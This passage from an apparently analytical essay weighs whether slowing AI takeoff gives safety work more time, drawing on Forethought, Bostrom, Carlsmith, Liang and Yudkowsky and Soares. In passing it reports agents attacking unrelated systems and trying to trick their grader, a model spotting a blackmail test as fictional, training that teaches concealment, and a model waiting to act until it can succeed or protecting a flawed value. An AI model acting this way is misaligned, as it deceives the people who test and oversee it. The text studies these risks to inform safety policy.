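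Some of the response in 2026 was quick, though. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, and Anthropic searched its old transcripts. Both companies already had the staff, records and computing power to do this, and the incident gave them a reason to. Legislatures are slower. If a binding American rule takes four to six years, a three-month delay in AI self-improvement will make little difference to whether the rule arrives in time.

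Forethought expects a slower takeoff to give institutions more warning of each problem and a better chance of having AI systems they can safely use to understand it and work out a response. The benefit should be greatest for problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming.

More time also makes money more useful. Forethought doubts that funders could spend tens of billions of dollars well if they had little time to start projects and train researchers. AI workers would be easier to add than human ones, because once a system can do a job, an organisation can run as many copies as it can afford. That would greatly increase capacity, provided the copies were trustworthy.

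### Work that more people can't speed up

Multiplying capacity by time treats the two as interchangeable, but some research has to happen in sequence. A team can't test a repair before designing it, and the result of one experiment often determines what the next should be. Suppose a correction involves *s* months of work that must happen in order, plus *w* researcher-months that people can divide among themselves. With *n* researchers, it takes

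*s* + *w*/*n* months.

The table uses made-up values of 6 months for *s* and 60 researcher-months for *w*.

| Researchers | Time needed | If the correction window is 5 months | If the window is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 months | Too late | Too late |
| 10 | 12 months | Too late | Too late |
| 60 | 7 months | Too late | In time |
| 600 | 6.1 months | Too late | In time |

In the table, a five-month window is too short for a team of any size, so capacity can't replace time. Three more months are enough for the teams of 60 and 600 but make no difference to the smaller ones. Extra time therefore helps most when an organisation already has plenty of capacity, which supports the capacity argument.

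Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that working in sequence has some advantages, but they expect the quantity of extra work in a slow takeoff to matter more. This was reasonable when few people worked on AI safety, because *w*/*n* was then probably the larger term. If AI systems come to do most of the research, *n* becomes very large and *s* accounts for most of the time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes the related point that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, how much time they have still matters.

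Human judgement may be one part of the work that stays slow. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a series of decisions, some of them "novel", meaning that an AI agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to make the novel decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide up the work. If each of these grows in proportion to the number of decisions *E*, total human effort is

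*H* = (*ν* + *c*) × *E*,

where *ν* is the share of novel decisions and *c* is the effort per decision spent on everything else. Better agents make the number in brackets smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, with 30% of decisions novel, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36.

Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of parallel computing. If a fraction *f* of a job must happen in sequence, adding processors can make the whole job at most 1/*f* times as fast. Similarly, if human judgement takes up a fifth of the time a correction needs, AI can speed up the correction at most fivefold, so a three-month correction would still take at least 18 days. In Forethought's scenario of ten years of progress in one, where task length doubles about every 12 days, it would double about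 one and a half times in those 18 days.

Liang's simulations only show what follows from their assumptions, and Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth in human effort is "essentially bookkeeping". Effort could grow more slowly than the task if agents learned during it, or if one high-level decision settled many smaller ones. When several people share the work, Liang's model allows calendar time, as opposed to total effort, to grow with the square root of the task's size, so a task four times as large takes only twice as long.

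Liang expects AI to be much better at applying existing knowledge than at speeding up research at the frontier. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose agents quickly reduced failures that already had tests. AI labour may replace much of the extra time that a slowdown would provide for fixing familiar flaws, but people would need more of that time themselves to fix new kinds of flaws.

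### Time spent on something else

A developer can also have the capacity but not use it for correction. If a developer puts 5% of its research into safety, a year's delay produces as much safety research as 2.4 months would at 25%. Changing the developer's priorities could therefore achieve more than a long delay, at least for work that people can do in parallel.

If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems should appear first in ordinary products, and companies will have a commercial reason to fix the ones that bother customers. By the time AI becomes dangerous, the industry might have years of practice fixing such problems.

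But this incentive covers only problems that someone can see. Suppose a social media company designs its feed to attract clicks. Users may tire of sensational posts and complain, and the company may then change the feed. If the feed also gradually narrows the range of opinions each person sees, few users will notice, because their own feed looks fine. After several rounds of complaints and fixes, only the hidden problems remain. The company may even have added new ones, since training a system to avoid complaints can also train it to conceal whatever causes them.

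On this view, a longer takeoff might not make the danger more obvious, because at every stage the most successful products would be the ones whose faults were hardest to see. One reply is that people who use a model every day do notice subtle faults, and that small disasters would alert everyone else. There is evidence for both positions. Users quickly recognised GPT-4o's flattery, but Sonnet 4.5 seems to have achieved its perfect score in the blackmail test partly because it recognised the scenario as fictional. Extra time is therefore likely to reduce visible flaws under ordinary commercial incentives, but it will reduce hidden ones only if someone is looking for them and the developer doesn't just train away the warning signs.

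Rules meant to slow AI down could also slow the safety research that the extra time is meant for. A commenter on *We can prevent progress* argues that slowing AI is valuable only if safety progress doesn't slow with it, and suspects that government red tape might slow safety research the most. A long halt could also deprive researchers of new models to study, so mistaken theories might survive for lack of evidence to disprove them.

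Carlsmith sees one of the harder problems in designing a slowdown as how to stop dangerous AI development while letting alignment research continue. Shutting down nearly all AI development is simple to describe, but it could also stop the research that the shutdown was meant to make time for. A workable system would also need some way to approve the next step once it was safe. The waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November addresses part of the problem by exempting safety work.

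### Failures that come too late to learn from

A more serious objection applies even to a developer with good tools and the will to use them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will have to get superintelligence right on the first attempt that matters, without the chance engineers in most fields have to learn from failure and try again. A model too weak to overpower people can't show what it would do if it were strong enough. Developers fix the faults it does show and build stronger models, until they build one that can resist correction. They will no longer be able to fix any flaw that appears only at that level.

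If the objection is right, practice on weaker models is useful only if it helps people anticipate the new failures. Suppose five new kinds of failure appear at the critical level, and there is an 80% chance that developers have prepared for each. If these chances are independent, the probability that they have prepared for all five is about 33% (0.8^5). An extra year spent removing faults from weaker models would not raise that probability unless it taught developers something about those five kinds of failure.

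Yudkowsky and Soares would also use extra time to build capacity, but by making people more capable instead of by practising on successive AI models. Bostrom describes their proposal as a global ban of unlimited duration on advanced AI, including research into better algorithms, though he thinks they want someone to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest using genetic engineering to create a team of exceptionally intelligent people who could guide the transition.

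People who expect gradual progress doubt that decisive failures would come without warning. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a dangerous tendency should appear in a weaker form first. The Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked systems unrelated to their task but did little economic damage, could be an example. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident gave developers a chance to respond before an attack on that scale.

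In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan gives another reason to expect early failures. He thinks systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in the real world before they can learn from those failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may be reluctant to act as test subjects, which would slow development and spread the failures out. This applies less to self-improvement inside a company, where a model could help build several successors without ever being released to customers.

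Weaker models might also help control stronger ones. Forethought describes using trusted models to monitor their successors, provide training signals and strengthen important systems against attack. It expects this to work less well when capability rises quickly, because the trusted model falls too far behind its successors.

These replies are persuasive for tendencies that appear while models are still weak, but less so for a model that waits to act until it can succeed. A weak model might also be bad at hiding its intentions, though. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, wrote openly about trying to trick the grader. As his remark about bacteria suggests, Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach people much about today's models. By the same reasoning, today's models could be just as uninformative about a superintelligence.

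### How much time would be enough?

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if developers used it to advance alignment. According to the Indian Express, he would use the time to run companies' operations more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models for longer. The writer thezvi thinks good operations and moderate caution solve most problems with today's systems but would not make superintelligence safe.

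Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping them. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

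Some critics think slowing down is the wrong aim. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, so the waiting periods would total 84 days.

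Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the connection explicit. In his simplest timing model, safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of causes that a successful superintelligence could prevent. For the people alive today, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

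(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the current yearly death rate (Bostrom uses 1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a cut of 10% a year). The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%. The last column ignores Bostrom's trade-off and gives the time needed to bring the risk down to 1%.

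| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait in Bostrom's model | Risk at launch | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% | 194 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 76 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 37 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 18 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 5.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |

If safety work cuts the risk by 2% a year, the best choice in the model is not to wait at all, because too many people would die before the risk fell appreciably. This is a numerical version of the capacity argument. The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to matter. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough.

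Amodei's estimate makes most sense if progress is fast. If the risk fell by half each year, two years would reduce a 50% risk to 12.5%, but if it fell by 10% each year, two years would reduce it only to about 40%. Lifland's "many years" fits a slower rate, a stricter target or both. Nobody has measured the actual rate, and it may change over time.

How much risk is acceptable in the model also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and he left the version focused on existential risk for future work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would not accept a 19% risk of catastrophe to avoid waiting a few more years.

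Carlsmith describes three factors that make AI development safer: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capabilities when necessary. He says developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next one will be safe, but he doesn't give a number of years. Faster safety progress reduces the restraint they need, and good evaluations tell them when to stop. He wants governments and companies to build the means of slowing down before they know how much they will need to use them. He rejects the idea that people worried about AI should give up on technical safety work and campaign only for restraint.

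Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about evaluation when he adds safety tests to his model. The best plan becomes a rule for responding to test results, not a fixed date. In his example, a system with a 20% risk passes a test 80% of the time, and one with a 95% risk passes only 5% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a single pass makes the safer one 16 times as likely. The tests are worse at distinguishing similar risks. With equal starting odds and a risk that stays the same throughout, even five passes in a row make a 10% risk only 1.8 times as likely as a 20% risk. Testing also adds nothing if decision-makers would launch regardless of the result.

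### When is a month worth most?

Bostrom thinks a month is most useful just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the actual system, raise its capabilities slowly, and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". In his model, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months and still fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow.

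Suppose, for illustration, that safety work cuts the risk by 2% a month before AGI and by 20% a month just after it. Ten months of work before AGI would then cut the risk by about 18%, slightly less than one month of work just after it. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is worth reaching AGI sooner so that the more productive stage starts earlier. That conclusion depends on the rates he assumed and on developers being willing to pause once they have AGI.

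A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that an early delay can also shorten the time available later if progress partly catches up afterwards. A halt that adds six months now and removes three later is worthwhile only if a late month is worth less than twice as much as an early one. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to accept another when it would help more.

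Extra months late in development also have disadvantages. Near-AGI systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the chance of war, and waiting would prolong that danger. The systems helping with research may also be harder to trust. A sound model could greatly speed up safety work, but it would have less to correct. If a model has a flawed value that it acts to protect, its help could be useless or misleading when people need it most. An estimate of the average research speedup from AI would hide this difference.

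Some capacity is also slow to build and has to exist before the critical stage begins. Developers can't train experienced auditors in a few weeks, and governments can't create a competent agency that quickly. Researchers need time to develop inspection methods that don't rely on the new model's honesty. An early delay is most useful for this kind of work, while detailed study of a particular model's flaws can't start until the model exists.
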